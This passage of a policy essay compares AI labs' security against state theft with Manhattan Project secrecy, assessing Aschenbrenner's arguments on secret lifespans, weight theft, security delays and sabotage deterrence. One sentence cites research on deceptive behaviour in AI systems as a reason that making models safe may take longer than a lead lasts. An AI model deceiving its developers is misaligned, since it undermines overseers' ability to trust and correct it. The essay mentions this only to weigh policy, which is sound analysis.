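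| Use of deception | Very limited, because lying to customers or investors can be fraud | Routine against the enemy, and sometimes used on the project's own workers |
| Risk of sabotage | Mainly from criminals and angry employees | High, because the enemy gains by destroying what it can't steal |

A developer can adopt some wartime measures without wartime law, such as the shielded rooms and staff checks in the SL5 draft. But it would have to persuade people to accept them, whereas the army could transfer a suspected employee to a remote post, as agents did with a reserve officer who had taken secret papers from the Chicago laboratory.

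### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher whom OpenAI dismissed over a shared document, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essays predicted AI with general human-level ability (AGI) by about 2027 and far more capable systems, or superintelligence, soon after. In his chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, and the two that follow up its themes, he argues that AI secrets will decide which country is strongest, so rival states will do almost anything to get them, and that private companies can't stop those states. He considers strict security worth the delay it causes because democracies would use a protected lead to make the technology safe.

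In *The Project*, he predicts that the government will take charge of the leading developers' work by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts rather than outright nationalisation. The idea soon spread beyond his essays. In 2024, the commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes.

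### How long an AI secret lasts

Aschenbrenner uses the example of graphite to show that secrets can be decisive. A German physicist measured it wrongly in 1941 and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor. Fermi's unpublished figure would have exposed the mistake. Germany turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of, and Aschenbrenner claims that this "ultimately doomed" its bomb programme. Weart more cautiously writes that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Later research by the historian Mark Walker weakens the example further. Another German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but army officials thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

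The best objection to the premise is that AI secrets don't last long. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. A state that stole a model could therefore typically download one about as good for free four months later. By comparison, America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, even with Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

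The four-month figure is an average across many abilities, and some secrets last longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers are less able to prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for Epoch's general index, the real gap could be closer to eight months.

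The gap could also widen under better security, though nobody knows how much longer the secrets would last. Open models may be only four months behind partly because their developers copy closed models' answers and learn closed labs' methods from departing staff.

The case for wartime secrecy depends largely on what a country could do with a few months' lead. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in months, in which case even a short lead could be decisive. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that he had assumed too easily that AGI was near. This objection is weaker now because AI has advanced a great deal since then. But if progress stays closer to its present pace, a secret that lasts four to eight months is worth protecting but doesn't justify a wartime regime.

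### Would rivals try, and could companies stop them?

Aschenbrenner's claim that rival states will try to steal AI secrets is the easiest to accept. He cites Linwei Ding's theft from Google and the scale of Chinese hacking. He also admitted in 2024 that China probably wasn't yet making its most extreme efforts, because its leaders didn't yet take AGI seriously enough. The main objection is that distillation and open models give a rival much of what it wants more easily. These alternatives should reduce thefts, but not remove the threat to a model that its developer keeps for internal use, since outsiders can't query it to distill it.

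The Manhattan Project's leaders guarded against Germany but lost their secrets to the Soviet Union, then an ally. An AI security system that concentrates on Chinese citizens could fail in the same way, especially since Theodore Hall, who volunteered to pass secrets to the Soviets, was an American.

Aschenbrenner relies partly on an unnamed security expert to judge whether companies can protect themselves. The expert thought that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could still probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 per cent. A government can also threaten leakers with prison. RAND also concluded that companies can't reach the highest security level alone.

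But governments have a poor record too, as Aschenbrenner partly acknowledges. His list of famous intrusions includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He also notes that trading firms keep methods secret that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. States don't usually direct their full espionage effort at these firms, but the firms show that private companies can protect ideas when they want to.

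The premise supports government help more strongly than government control. Agencies could help while the developers remained private, much as Nevo proposes. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* makes the related point that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet the government mostly buys them from private suppliers. Weights may need more protection than these goods because a thief can copy them as a single file, but that doesn't require the state to run the developers.

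### What a protected lead is for

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would leave time to make AI safe, while a two-month lead would leave none. With the longer lead, a country could pause for six months at a dangerous point. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China and others a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. He compares this with how the United States handled nuclear technology.

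The nuclear precedent is much less encouraging than he suggests. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued, and the United States used its bombs against Japan. According to CERN Courier, scientists in Chicago had tried to warn officials that the ideas behind the bomb couldn't stay secret and that nuclear weapons would need international control. The United States proposed such control in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, after five countries had tested them.

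So a long lead gave the United States a chance to secure an agreement but did not produce one. An AI developer or government would also be under pressure to use its lead to build stronger models, especially if it doubted the lead would last. Strict secrecy makes this harder to prevent, because outsiders can't see whether anyone is using the extra time for safety work.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes that struggle more likely. If American officials treat a safety agreement as hopeless, they won't put much effort into one, and their Chinese counterparts will notice. Aschenbrenner had already argued that any agreement would be unstable, because a country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. That is a serious problem. Inspections could reduce it, but secrecy on both sides would make them harder.

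Some of Aschenbrenner's forecasts have also gone wrong. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that he predicted computing and energy well but politics less well. Commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security response he expected. Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems weakens Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. If making a model safe takes longer than the lead lasts, a modest gain in secrecy won't be enough.

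### Is the delay worth it?

Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow research by 10 per cent, but he thinks it is better to make 90 per cent of the progress and keep the secrets than to go at full speed and have everything stolen. A company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind its American competitors, so he wants all of them to accept it together. He also argues that companies will have to tighten security eventually, and that doing so gradually will be less disruptive than a sudden crackdown.

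This comparison depends on how likely theft is. Suppose a developer leads a foreign rival by four months and both advance at the same speed. Security that slows the developer by 10 per cent would reduce the lead to 2.8 months after a year. Without it, a theft would reduce the lead to one month. If p is the chance of a theft during the year, the expected lead without the extra security is

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

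months. This is less than 2.8 only if p is above 40 per cent. If security slowed the developer by 20 per cent, the lead would shrink to 1.6 months, and p would have to be above 80 per cent. The example is generous to security, since it assumes that the measures stop every theft.

Aschenbrenner puts p, the probability of theft, close to 100 per cent, so on his assumptions the delay is clearly worthwhile. Someone who thinks theft is rare would conclude from the same formula that it is not. The formula measures only the lead and omits the harm a stolen model could do.

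*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a state would slow both safety research and work on more capable models. If both slow by the same proportion, the developer's models would gain dangerous abilities later, but the developer would be no better prepared for them.

### Secrecy and the risk of attack

A state that can't steal a rival's project may try to destroy it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence should expect sabotage, because its rivals would fear permanent defeat. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and could in principle extend to bombing data centres. They think the threat already exists and could discourage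 reckless projects if governments manage it well, but they don't advocate attacks.

Aschenbrenner recognises the danger in a footnote, where he writes that states will have a big incentive to disable each other's computing clusters before one pulls ahead. His answer is to defend the sites and win quickly. But a rival watching a fortified, secret project will find it hard to tell a defensive programme from a bid for dominance. It has a reason to attack if

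q × L > C

where q is its estimate of the chance that the project is such a bid, L is what it would lose if the bid succeeded, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If L is 100 and C is 20, the rival attacks once q goes above 20 per cent. Inspections that showed a project's purpose might keep q at 10 per cent, while complete secrecy could push it to 30.

During the Second World War, the Allies sent commandos and then bombers against the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water, because they feared that Germany was close to an atomic bomb. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial bomb programme, but its secrecy made the project look more dangerous than it was.

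Sabotage has limits as a deterrent. The attacker has to know where the important computers are and when to act, and a developer could move its work to another site. Cyberattacks are also hard to attribute, so the wrong country might suffer the retaliation. Still, the threat of sabotage gives governments a good reason to let rivals verify the size and purpose of the largest training runs while keeping weights and methods secret.

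### Where the atomic comparison fails

The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants and was its only customer. Private investors own today's AI developers and expect them to earn money, and each developer competes with others a few miles away. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on more than 100 interviews, concludes that even setting up and securing a national project would be difficult. Merging the developers would remove some of the commercial pressure, but it would also replace several competing attempts with a single organisation and its mistakes.

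Hundreds of millions of people around the world use AI models, whereas nobody outside the army needed to use the atomic bomb. Each answer a model gives also reveals a little about it. The June order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos led the company to cut off American customers too. A wartime secrecy regime would probably have to keep the best models off the market, which would be very expensive for the developers that are supposed to fund the research.

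In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, so Breit's committee could control the subject with a few letters. Thousands of people now work on AI in companies and universities across many countries, and several of the leading Chinese developers publish their methods, so a foreign group is much more likely to find a withheld idea by itself. Building an atomic bomb also required uranium or plutonium, which took enormous factories to produce. Someone who steals a training method similarly needs many advanced chips to use it, but someone who steals the finished weights needs far fewer.

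The largest difference is that the United States isn't at war. In 1944, when War Department officials needed hundreds of millions of dollars for the bomb, they told seven leaders of Congress about it, and most other members accepted that they couldn't know. Even Aschenbrenner thinks the government shouldn't repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the main officials of an AI project. Employees and the public would also be less willing to accept restrictions without a visible enemy or soldiers at the front. When the war ended, Congress had to decide which atomic secrets to keep, but emergency rules for AI could last indefinitely unless the law that created them set an expiry date.
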